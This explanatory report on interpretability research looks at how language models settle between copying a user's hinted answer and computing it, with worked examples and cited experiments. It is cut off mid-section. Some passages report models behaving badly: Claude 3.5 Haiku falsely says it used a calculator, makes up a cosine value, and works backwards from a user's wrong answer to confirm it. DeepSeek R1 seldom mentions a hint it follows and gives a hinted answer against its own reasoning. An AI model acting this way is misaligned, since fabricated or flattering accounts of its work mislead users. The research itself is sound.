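# Using a Hint or Computing the Answer: How Competing Strategies Inside a Language Model Are Settled

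## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants run on such models, and users often send them a question along with their own answer. For example, a user might ask for 57 + 39 and add, "I got 86." The correct sum is 96 (the user forgot to carry the one). The assistant can add the numbers itself, in which case the user's answer makes no difference, or it can copy 86 from the prompt.

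What inside the model decides between the two answers? The usual explanation, that the model outputs the user's number when it is unsure of its own, is plausible, but the reply alone can't confirm it because it is a claim about what happens inside the model. An assistant that outputs 86 may have failed to add, or it may have added correctly somewhere in the network and output 86 anyway.

In this report, a *hint* is any text in the prompt that names or implies an answer, whether right or wrong, and a *strategy* is a way of arriving at an output. Strategies differ in what the output depends on. If the user's remark changes from 86 to 71, a model that is computing still outputs 96, while a model that is copying now outputs 71. A *circuit* is a set of components in the model that together carry out one identifiable piece of processing, such as adding two numbers or fetching an earlier word.

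### From a prompt to a next token

A model works on *tokens*, which are words, word fragments and special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a long reply comes from many separate predictions.

In *pretraining*, developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a *base model*. In *post-training*, they use examples, human preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. A habit of following hints could come from either stage.

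Current language models are mostly transformers, a design that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe in a form that suits the study of circuits. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3, a model from 2020), and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The running total at each token position is the *residual stream*. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at the end is just a sum:

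final vector = token's starting vector + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLP layers added

An *attention head* moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It compares the current position with each earlier one to assign a weight, then adds a weighted sum of information from those positions to the current residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that how a head weights the positions is separable from what information it moves. An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately.

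In the example, the model makes its prediction at the last position of the prompt, and the 86 appears earlier. To copy it, the model needs at least one attention head that attends to the 86 and carries forward information favouring 86 as the output. To compute the answer, the model also needs heads to carry forward information from 57 and 39, which appear earlier too, and further processing to combine them.

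This design lets traces of both answers, 96 and 86, travel through the model side by side, so the model doesn't have to choose between them early. Residual streams run from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128, so two heads can write to the same vector without changing each other's contribution. According to Elhage and colleagues, information that a component has added stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Their detailed analysis covers toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and they report much less success with MLP layers. Large transformers have the same additive structure, but researchers have to establish for each model whether its heads divide the work as neatly.

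At the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed table of numbers, the *unembedding matrix*, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that everything adds up to one. If z(a) is the logit of token a, then

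p(a) = exp(z(a)) / sum of exp(z(b)) over all tokens b

The relative probability of two rival answers depends only on the difference between their logits, called the *margin*, because p(96) / p(86) = exp(z(96) − z(86)). If 96 and 86 are single tokens and every other token has negligible probability, a margin of 3 in favour of 96 gives it about 95% of the probability, a margin of 1 about 73%, and a margin of 0.1 about 52%.

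If the software always picks the most probable token, a margin of 0.1 produces the same reply as a margin of 3, so the user cannot tell a near tie from a large margin. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a near tie makes the assistant give the wrong answer almost half the time.

### Tools for looking inside

The most direct way to test whether a component matters is *ablation*, which means switching it off and seeing how the output changes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next token should be "an", because the word after it is "accountant". Inside the models they found *features*, patterns of activity that each stand for roughly one concept, and some of these represented "accountant" before the model had output anything. Setting those features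 to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Where a model had got the article wrong, multiplying the features by five improved its performance sharply. Multiplying randomly chosen features by five had no effect, which makes the result much more believable.

An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. If a researcher cuts one path, the model may still produce the answer through the other, so an unchanged output doesn't show that the first path was unused.

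*Patching* replaces a component's activity instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies activity from one run into the other. With the sum, one prompt could carry the hint 86 and the other the hint 71. If copying a single head's activity from the second run into the first changes the output from 86 to 71, that head carries the hint. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features identified on a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

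Patching can also show that information about a coming answer is readable inside a model but has little influence on the output. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. For some of the models, a small classifier could predict the animal fairly well from the activity at the end of the prompt, before the sentence had begun. They then replaced the activity at that position, in every layer, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The output switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than one case in ten. Similarly, a trace of 96 inside a model that outputs 86 doesn't by itself show that a computing circuit was pushing the output toward 96.

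The *logit lens*, a technique from 2020, shows what a model would output if it stopped early. Researchers take the unembedding matrix, which is normally applied to the last layer's vector, and apply it to an earlier layer's vector. This gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring token is the prediction at that layer. Repeating this at each layer shows where 86 overtakes 96, or whether it leads from the start. The method assumes that a direction in the vector means the same thing at every layer, and often it doesn't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that its output is hard to interpret even where it seems to work, because representations drift from layer to layer.

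*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a later refinement, the Jacobian lens, that corrects for this drift. For each layer, the method calculates how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. It uses that average effect to translate an early layer's vector into the final layer's terms, then applies the unembedding matrix. Readings from roughly the first third of the model are still noisy and mostly uninterpretable, so finding no sign of an answer in an early layer is weak evidence that the answer isn't there.

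Ablation and patching require researchers to choose a component to test. An *attribution graph* can help them find one by mapping which features influenced which others on the way from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first train a *replacement model*, in which features that are easier to interpret stand in for the MLP layers. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. For a given prompt, they hold the original model's attention weights fixed and add "error nodes" that make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The influence of one feature on another is then the first feature's activity times the strength of the connection. Since the full graph can have millions of connections, a program prunes it, by default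 reducing the number of nodes about tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group them by hand.

Such a graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the real one, so it has to be tested by ablating or swapping features in the real model. Without its error nodes, the best replacement for a small 18-layer research model produced the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, from a set that left out the easiest cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

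Each graph also describes a single prompt. Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen compare the graphs to "execution traces" in a joint review by several research groups, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds two numbers in general.

Attribution graphs treat attention weights as fixed, which is a particular problem for studying hints. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". A known kind of circuit does this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to "Sally" in the output. It omits the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that earlier word. By default, the graph also omits features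 that other features have suppressed. If a circuit that computes the answer loses because it was suppressed, the graph may show no computation.

### Ameisen's conjecture

In a 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *The Utility of Interpretability*, Anthropic researcher Ameisen, lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, gave the clearest explanation of how a model might come to use a hint instead of computing the answer. He had just described a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku could not compute a cosine and worked backwards from the user's suggested answer. Co-host Vibhu Sapra suspected that post-training was the cause, arguing that rewarding a model for replies people like might well teach it to go along with whatever they tell it.

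Ameisen had a different intuition. In pretraining, a model is trained only to predict the next token, on text where maths problems mostly come with correct answers. If the context already contains the answer, finding it there is easier than calculating it. He said a model will therefore use any hint it finds, even when it could have computed the answer. He bet 100 dollars that a model that does this after fine-tuning already does it straight after pretraining. To win the bet against him, someone would need a model whose post-trained version follows hints but whose base version does not. The other host proposed testing Qwen 3, since its developers had released both versions. Hanna and Ameisen later worked on that family, but its models of up to 14 billion parameters were too weak for tasks like the cosine problem, so evidence on the bet has to come from other experiments.

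Sapra then pointed out that a good model told that three times four is 26 won't use the 26 when asked for three times four plus eight. Ameisen agreed and described circuits running in parallel. One circuit gives 12 as the product, while another, of the Aunt Sally kind, repeats the number that followed those words last time. Both add to the logits, and some of the mistakes people see happen when the wrong circuit "barely edged out" the right one. He suspected that the same thing happens when models rank 9.11 above 9.8.

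The claim about parallel circuits had the best evidence at the time. Lindsey and colleagues report several paths at work on almost every prompt they investigated, sometimes cooperating and sometimes competing. The claim that the losing circuit loses only narrowly was a guess. Ameisen said of the 9.11 case that "we haven't looked at it", and when asked whether the team had compared base models with post-trained ones, he said "not yet". The team's graphs also took attention as given. Since a copying circuit depends on attention, the graphs were poorly suited to showing why the circuit that uses the hint is as strong as it is.

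The two halves of the conjecture are also in some tension. If pretraining teaches a model to prefer any hint to its own calculation, even where it can calculate, then an assistant given the hint 86 for 57 + 39 should tell the user the sum is 86, and Sapra's objection applies in full. Parallel circuits soften this, because the computing circuit still supports the correct answer. The outcome then depends on how strongly each circuit supports its answer, and Ameisen said very little about that. The natural candidate for what sets this strength is the model's confidence in its own result. By Ameisen's account, the model's guesses on the cosine problem without a hint scatter between −1 and 1, so no single answer has much support and a hint can easily prevail. But a model that adds two-digit numbers reliably should strongly favor 96, so if it still outputs 86, low confidence can't be the reason.

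## Four ways to reach an answer: computing, copying, working backwards and checking

Ameisen's conjecture is about two circuits, one that computes the answer and one that copies the user's. Claude 3.5 Haiku used a third strategy with the cosine, working backwards. Checking is a fourth, because a user who adds "I got 86" wants to know whether 86 is right as well as what the sum is. The output depends on different things under each strategy.

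### Definitions and the swap test

A model is *computing* when it derives the answer from the question, so that changing the hint leaves the answer unchanged. It doesn't have to use a textbook method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the company's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes how the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one estimating the sum and another working out its last digit. The model is computing because both paths start from 36 and 59, even though it incorrectly describes carrying the 1 when asked how it got 95.

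*Copying* means moving an answer that is already in the context to the output. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in the Aunt Sally text. At the first mention, attention heads carry "Aunt" forward to the position of "Sally", which marks Sally as an aunt's name. When "Aunt" appears again, other heads attend to the name of an aunt or uncle and copy "Sally" forward. When the researchers hid the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from those heads, the model stopped copying and predicted generic aunts' names instead. Models also copy answers to maths problems. According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), small Qwen models work towards an answer step by step when they write a solution themselves, but mostly copy the stated answer when given a finished solution.

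A model answering a multiple-choice question can be computing the answer even though, in a sense, it always repeats a letter from the prompt. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Features for "correct answer" at the 1945 option attracted the attention of certain heads, which then carried the B forward. If the question were instead when the American Civil War ended, a model working this way should output C. This counts as computing because the letter depends on the question.

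A model is *working backwards* when it starts from the hinted answer and produces the intermediate step that would lead to it. This takes a problem with at least two steps. Suppose the model should calculate x = f(n) and then the answer g(x). Given a hint h, it can skip f altogether and look for a value x* that satisfies

g(x*) = h

The intermediate step then depends on the hint and on g, the later operations, but not on n, the number in the question. To a reader, x* followed by a correct application of g looks just like a calculation.

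*Checking* means judging whether a stated answer fits the question, and it produces a verdict such as "yes" or "incorrect". The verdict depends on both the question and the hint. Changing either one can flip it, but if both change and still match, the verdict should stay "yes". One way to check is to compute the answer and compare it with the hint.

Two swaps separate the strategies. The researcher changes the hint and holds the question fixed, then changes the question and holds the hint fixed.

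| Strategy | Output | New hint, same question | New question, same hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | An answer | Stays the same | Becomes the answer to the new question |
| Copying | The hinted answer | Becomes the new hint | Stays the same |
| Working backwards | An intermediate step | Becomes a step that leads to the new hint | Changes only if the later operations change |
| Checking | A verdict | Flips if the new hint no longer fits, or now does | Flips if the hint no longer fits, or now does |

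In the 57 + 39 example, the first swap changed the hint from 86 to 71. The second swap keeps the hint at 86 and changes the sum to 57 + 49. A model that computes the answer now outputs 106, while one that copies the hint still outputs 86.

Both swaps are necessary. If a model ignores the hint and makes up a number, its answer can stay the same when the hint changes, just as a computed answer would. Only a new question with a different correct answer exposes the guess. Answers can also change by chance, so the researcher has to either set the software to pick the most probable token every time or run each prompt many times.

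Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, ran the hint half of this test on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the models thousands of multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each option hinted in turn. They call a reply "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted option, "resistant" if it keeps its original answer against the hint, and "aligned" if the hint names the option it chose without a hint. Nearly all replies fall into one of these groups. Resistant replies were most common on algebra problems, and the models switched much more often on commonsense questions. The labels show whether the hint changed the answer, but a motivated reply could come from copying or from working backwards, and an aligned reply could come from any strategy.

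To find out more, researchers have to look inside the model. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a transformer to report a chosen digit of a number written in another base. It was 99.83% accurate on new combinations of number and base. Simple classifiers could read the intermediate values of a step-by-step method from the model's activity. This makes it plausible that the model calculates step by step, but showing that it relies on those values requires a causal test.

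*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes a test that uses pairs of problems with the same final answer but different intermediate values. If the model uses the intermediate value, patching it from one problem into the other should produce a new answer that is correct for neither. An earlier experiment from the same work found that a number that looked like the result of a calculation was mostly a copy. Patching only the part of the activity that carried a copied digit had the predicted effect in 83% of cases, compared with 1% for patching the part that represented the intermediate value, with the copy and the final answer removed.

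### Three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three problems in which it had to find a number, multiply it by five and round down to a whole number (the "floor"). In all three replies, the first digit after the decimal point in the number it wrote was 8. The attribution graphs for that 8 are very different.

The easy problem was floor(5 × √0.64). The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4, which is correct, but wanted to be sure. In the graph, features for 64 and for taking a square root lead to features for "the square root of 64 is 8", and these lead to the output 8. This path doesn't pass through the user's hint. The model wrote that √0.64 is 0.8, multiplied by five to get 4 and told the user that the hand calculation was right.

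For the next problem, the researchers replaced the square root with cos(23423) and left out the hint. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. It gave the value as −0.8939 and arrived at −5. In radians, which the model used, the cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

The graph for this reply shows no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense: the model makes up an answer without regard for the truth. They allow that the graph could have missed something. For instance, the model might favour certain digits because it has learned that the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1. That would still be an informed guess, which is not one of the four strategies.

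The last problem was floor(5 × cos(23423)) again, but this time the user claimed to have got 4. The model first says, correctly, that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so five times it lies between −5 and 5. Then it gives the cosine as about 0.8, multiplies by five to get about 4, and confirms the user's result. In the graph, the 4 comes from the user's hint, and the 5 comes partly from the question and partly from the model's own earlier remark about multiplying by five. Together they activate features for dividing by 5, then features for "4 / 5 is 0.8", and then the output 8. The model used the multiplication it was about to do to work backwards from the hint to the cosine value that would give 4.

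In the notation above, the model needed an x* for which floor(5 × x*) is 4, so any value from 0.8 to just under 1 would work. Its probabilities for the digit after "0." fit this, with 67% on 8 and 13% on 9.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested each part of this path in the real model by inhibiting the five groups of features (the 4, the 5, the division by 5, "4 / 5 is 0.8" and the output 8) one at a time. They pushed each group to minus five times its normal activity, which is a stronger intervention than switching it off. In every case the probability of 8 fell from 67% to 9% or less, so all five groups helped to produce it. In three of the five tests the most likely next digit became 4, with a probability between 80% and 97%. The model may copy the hint when it can no longer divide it by five, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

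The researchers also ran the hint swap, which gave the clearest evidence in the study. With the hints 1, 2 and 3, the model gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which are the hints divided by five, and its final answer matched the hint each time. On the square-root problem, it wrote 0.8 whatever the hint was and always finished with 4. With the hint 1 there, it noted the mismatch, repeated the calculation and got 4 again. With the hints 2 and 3, it wrote that its original calculation had been wrong, then repeated the same calculation and got the same result.

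When the hint was 3, which is the correct answer, the model reached it from an incorrect cosine of 0.6. So a model can work backwards from a correct hint, and someone who marked only the final answer would not notice that it had done so.

Lindsey and colleagues varied only the hint in this test. It would also be easy to keep the hint at 4 and vary the problem. Replacing 23423 with another large number should leave the cosine at about 0.8, while replacing the five with a ten should change it to 0.4. Inhibiting the 5 features partly tests this, since it shows that the multiplier matters, but there is no comparable test of whether 23423 matters.

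The bigger gap is that the graphs can't show why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that features for sycophancy, or for using hints, might be involved. Because the graphs take attention as given, they describe what the model did with the 4 after attending to it, when the choice between using the hint and guessing had already been made. The model used the hint only on the problem it couldn't compute, which fits the usual explanation. But this comparison covers just one easy question and one impossible one, put to a single model by researchers who had a clear guess about what they would find. In its summary, Anthropic says only that Claude "sometimes" works backwards when it has a hint.

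### Checking without computing

In both hinted problems, the user was asking the model to check 4. When Kamath and colleagues studied simpler checks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they didn't find the model working out its own answer and comparing it with the one given, though they had expected something like this.

Their method fills in part of what the earlier graphs left out. How strongly a head attends to an earlier position depends on a score, and this score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position. Listing the largest contributions shows why the head attended where it did. (The examples they published don't include the cosine problem, so the question about the hint remains open.)

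The researchers asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red" it answered "No". They found two sets of attention heads that react directly to the pairing of object and colour. *Concordance heads* attend from the colour back to "banana" when the two go together, and they activate features for plausible properties of things. *Discordance heads* attend to "banana" when the two clash, and they activate features for statements that don't fit. These features then lead to "Yes" or "No". The researchers found no clear evidence of a step in the graph where "banana" and "color" produce "yellow", which should be there if Haiku first retrieved the colour of bananas and then compared it with the stated colour.

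The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the real model. In the yellow prompt, they turned a "yellow" feature down and a "red" feature up, but only in the input that determines where these heads attend. The concordance heads stopped attending to "banana", the discordance heads started, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling up the output of even one such head could flip an answer.

The concordance heads had to be pushed harder to turn "No" into "Yes" than the discordance heads did to turn "Yes" into "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest that a stated answer may have to pass several checks before the model accepts it, while a single mismatch is enough for the model to reject it. People similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 at a glance because the number is far too big.

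The same heads seem to check arithmetic. Haiku answered "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when the 5 became a 6. At the 23, it had features for numbers that are five apart, as 18 and 23 are. The concordance heads responded when these features matched the 5 in the question, and the discordance heads responded when they clashed with the 6. Recognising that two numbers are five apart is itself arithmetic, but again there was no clear sign that the model had first added 18 and 5 to get a sum it could compare with 23.

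Kamath and colleagues studied only a handful of prompts and call their conclusion preliminary. Parts of their graphs also remain unexplained, so a step's absence from them is weaker evidence than a step that researchers can find and manipulate. The result is more convincing because *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found a similar separation with different methods and in different models.

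The researchers studied four small models: Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a version of it specialised in maths, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini. Each prompt gave a short word problem with a worked solution and asked whether the solution was correct. Every sum added two single-digit numbers and had a two-digit result. In one type of error, the solution got the sum wrong but ended with the right number, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In the other type, the sum was right but the final number was wrong. The researchers wrote eight templates and generated 6,000 pairs of prompts from each, with an error in one prompt of each pair. They counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both prompts correctly. Qwen-2.5-1.5B scored about 60%, Llama and Phi between 86% and 90%, and the maths version of Qwen about 99%.

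Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated how much each connection between the models' components affected the verdict. Between 100 and 900 connections, under 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. Many of these connections ran through attention heads in the middle layers, at the position of the final number. These heads, which the researchers call *consistency heads*, compare digits. One head in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B attends strongly from the digits of the final number to the digits of the stated sum when they match, and other heads do so when they differ.

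A model that relies on such heads should have trouble when both numbers are wrong in the same way, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," and all four models did. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-1.5B fell to about 12% because it called most of the flawed solutions valid. Yet all four models got the sum right every time they had to complete it themselves.

The researchers then showed that the consistency heads cause the failure. They ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on a solution with the same wrong number in both places and replaced the activity of six consistency heads with their activity from a prompt where the two numbers disagreed. Patching just these six heads was enough to control the verdict. For comparison, they patched six randomly chosen heads that aren't consistency heads.

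The model can calculate the correct sum but doesn't use it to check the stated one, apparently because of the order of the layers. A layer can use only the output of earlier layers. The consistency heads operate in the middle layers, but a simple classifier could read the correct sum from the residual stream only in the higher layers. The sum is therefore available too late for those heads to compare it with the stated one.

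Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by feeding the output of an upper layer back into a lower one. The model reads 16 as two tokens, a 1 and a 6, and at the 1 its upper layers predict what the next digit should be. The researchers took the layer 22 vector at the 1 and added it to layer 1 at the second digit, where the lower layers could use it. This improved accuracy on the matching errors by around 81%, and the model hardly got worse at spotting errors in the sum alone. Evidently the middle layers can use the correct sum if it reaches them in time.

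These results come from small 2024 models doing very easy sums, and the researchers leave open whether larger models have the same gap. But the order of the layers constrains every transformer that gives its verdict in a single step. A model can avoid this constraint by writing out its own sum first, because the written digits go back in at the bottom layer. The separation may also extend beyond sums. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports one for engineering problems about beams and disks.

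A false hint can therefore pass a check that doesn't compute the answer. Suppose a user writes "57 + 39 = 86, so I have 86 left." A head that compares the two 86s detects a match. A check of the last digit would also pass, since 7 + 9 ends in 6, and so would a check of whether the result should be even. These shortcuts miss the error of forgetting to carry the one. This matters for the usual explanation of why hints win, because if a model accepts 86 on these grounds, it never compared 86 with 96, and its confidence in 96 played no part.

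### Cases that strain the definitions

When a hint is correct and the model can solve the problem, computing and copying produce the same answer, as in the square-root problem with the hint 4 and every reply that Mirtaheri and Belkin call aligned. Researchers usually try to tell the two apart by swapping in a wrong hint. But a model might well compute when the hint looks wrong and copy when it looks right. Researchers would then be right that the model computed on the new prompt, but wrong to conclude that it had also computed on the original.

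Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found signs that correct hints can affect a model's reasoning even when they don't change its answers. They gave DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, 445 puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. Without a hint, it solved all but one. In one condition, they added a developer's note saying that the correct answer was A. The note stayed the same while the puzzles changed, as in the question half of the swap test. A was the correct answer to 146 of the puzzles. R1's answers to these didn't change, but it double-checked its reasoning in only 45.2% of them, down from 62.3% without the note. It mentioned the note in only two.

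By the definitions above, R1 still seems to have computed its answers to these puzzles, but how long it kept working depended on the hint. Cornish and Rogers measured double-checking by counting phrases such as "recheck" and searches for alternative orderings as signs of it, so the change may be more in how the model writes than in how it computes. The model also double-checked less when given a milder hint, in which the user said they thought the answer was A, but that difference could be due to chance.

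In other replies, the model uses the hint only to confirm a result. On the square-root problem, Haiku first worked out 4 and then told the user that the hand calculation was correct. Swapping the hint reverses the verdict but leaves the 4 unchanged, so the 4 comes from computing and the verdict from checking. The definitions therefore have to apply to each part of a reply separately. On the cosine problem, the model confirmed the user's result whether the hint was 1, 2, 3 or 4. By these definitions, that verdict didn't come from checking, even though it reads like the conclusion of a check.

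A model can mention a hint without following it. In 299 puzzles, the developer's note pointed to a wrong answer. R1 mentioned the note in 283 of them but switched to A in only 31, so a mention is poor evidence that the model adopted the hint. Traces of the hint inside the model are poor evidence too. Mirtaheri and Belkin used the internal activity of two of their models at the end of the written reasoning to identify which option the prompt had hinted at. Their accuracy was over 86%, and it stayed high where the final answer went against the hint.

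The wrong notes did make R1 compute more, though it mostly reached the same answer as it had without them. It double-checked its reasoning in 99.7% of the puzzles with a wrong note, compared with 62.9% without the note, and its replies were longer.

The 31 switches are harder to classify. In 30 of them R1 openly referred to the note, and it often began with correct reasoning and then looked for an interpretation that would make A correct. In one reply it worked out that a raven was second from the right, which made B the answer, and said that this conflicted with the note. It still gave the hinted answer, A.

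## Several strategies at work at once, and how their effects add up

The swap test assigns each output to one strategy, but the network may have run several to produce it. The components that compute 96 and those that copy 86 can both add to the residual stream, and the network computes the logits of both answers from the total.

### Contributions and the margin

Because the final vector is a sum and the unembedding matrix only multiplies it, each token's logit is a sum too. If c1(a) is what component 1 contributes to the logit of token a, and so on, then

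z(a) = s × (c1(a) + c2(a) + c3(a) + ...)

The factor s comes from a normalisation step that rescales the final vector before the unembedding. For two rival answers a and b, the margin is

z(a) − z(b) = s × ([c1(a) − c1(b)] + [c2(a) − c2(b)] + ...)

Since s is the same for every token, it affects the size of the margin but not which answer leads.

Researchers call measuring these terms *direct logit attribution*. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) extended the method to split a head's contribution by the position it came from. For the sum 57 + 39, this could show how much of a head's contribution came from the 39 and how much came from the hint.

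Two strategies *cooperate* on a prompt when they favour the same answer and *compete* when they favour different ones. If computing gives 96, it cooperates with copying when the user's hint is 96 and competes with it when the hint is 86, even though each circuit may work the same way in both cases.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a prompt says that three times four is 26 and then asks for 3 × 4. A computing circuit adds 3.0 to the logit of "12", and a copying circuit adds 2.6 to the logit of "26". These figures are invented. To keep things simple, the two circuits don't affect each other, s is 1, and "12" and "26" are the only candidates. Then

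margin = 3.0 − 2.6 = 0.4

p(12) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)) ≈ 0.60

If the software always picks the most probable token, the reply is 12. Small changes to either circuit reverse this:

| Situation | Added to "12" | Added to "26" | Margin for "12" | Probability of "12" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Copying slightly stronger | 3.0 | 3.1 | −0.1 | 48% |
| Computing slightly weaker | 2.5 | 2.6 | −0.1 | 48% |
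| Copying switched off | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Computing switched off | 0 | 2.6 | −2.6 | 7% |

The most likely answer changes if the computing circuit's contribution falls by more than about 13% or the copying circuit's rises by more than about 15%. Normalisation can't change which answer is most likely. The probability of "12" would be 69% with s at 2 and 55% with s at 0.5.

This is the kind of narrow contest Ameisen had in mind. But a contest isn't necessarily close just because contributions add up. If the computing circuit added 9.0 to "12", the copying circuit would have to become more than three times as strong to win. That may well be the situation in a good model asked for something as familiar as 3 × 4, which would explain why Sapra expected it to ignore the 26. We can only find out how close such contests usually are by measuring real models.

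### Paths that support the same answer

Chughtai and colleagues studied how models complete statements such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. Some attention heads attend to the subject, "Colosseum", and raise the logits of words associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others attend to the words "country of" and raise the logits of many countries, including Italy and Spain, largely regardless of the subject. A third group does both, and MLP layers also raise the logits of countries in general. Most of these mechanisms could not produce the answer alone, but they all raise the logit of Italy, and their contributions add up to make it the highest.

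The heads that attend to the subject also raise the logits of answers to other questions about it. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still raises the logit of "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. So answers compete even on ordinary prompts with no misleading hint, though the wrong ones usually get too little support to matter. The details may differ in larger models, where preliminary results suggested that the heads that attend to the relation depend more on the subject.

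In the Dallas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches Austin both in two steps, through Texas, and by a direct shortcut, so both paths lead to the same answer. To test the two-step path, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited its groups of features one at a time. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other states' capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The model therefore reaches Austin by combining two largely separate contributions, "name a capital" and "something in Texas".

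When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones and the model answered "Sacramento", the two paths presumably competed, since the shortcut from Dallas would still have favoured "Austin". The researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, so the result doesn't show that the two-step path is normally stronger.

Later work found the two-step path in other settings. *ADAG* (2026) reports very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automated method that found features for the intermediate state in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing these features made the correct capital less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely. The same was true on questions the model had answered incorrectly, so the two-step path was apparently already supporting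 the right answer there, but not strongly enough.

Haiku also combines two paths to compute 36 + 59, but neither path arrives at an answer alone. One path estimates the sum. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Its features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activate features for sums that end in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

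Related experiments by the same team show how separate the paths are. When the researchers inhibited the features for the final 6 in 36, Haiku confidently answered 98. The size estimate survived and only the last digit changed. (An 8 is what you get by adding 9 to 9, but inhibiting the final 9 instead gave 91, not the 92 that the same logic would predict, so it's best not to read too much into the exact digits.)

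If Haiku adds 57 and 39 in the same way, the last-digit path supports numbers that end in 6. These include both the correct answer, 96, and the hinted answer, 86, so this path raises both logits about equally and barely changes the difference between them. Only the size estimate can favor 96 over 86. If the hint were 83 instead, both paths would favor 96.

### Arithmetic as many small contributions

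A path such as the size estimate itself has many parts. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, broke arithmetic down into single neurons, the units that make up an MLP layer. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The researchers studied four base models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

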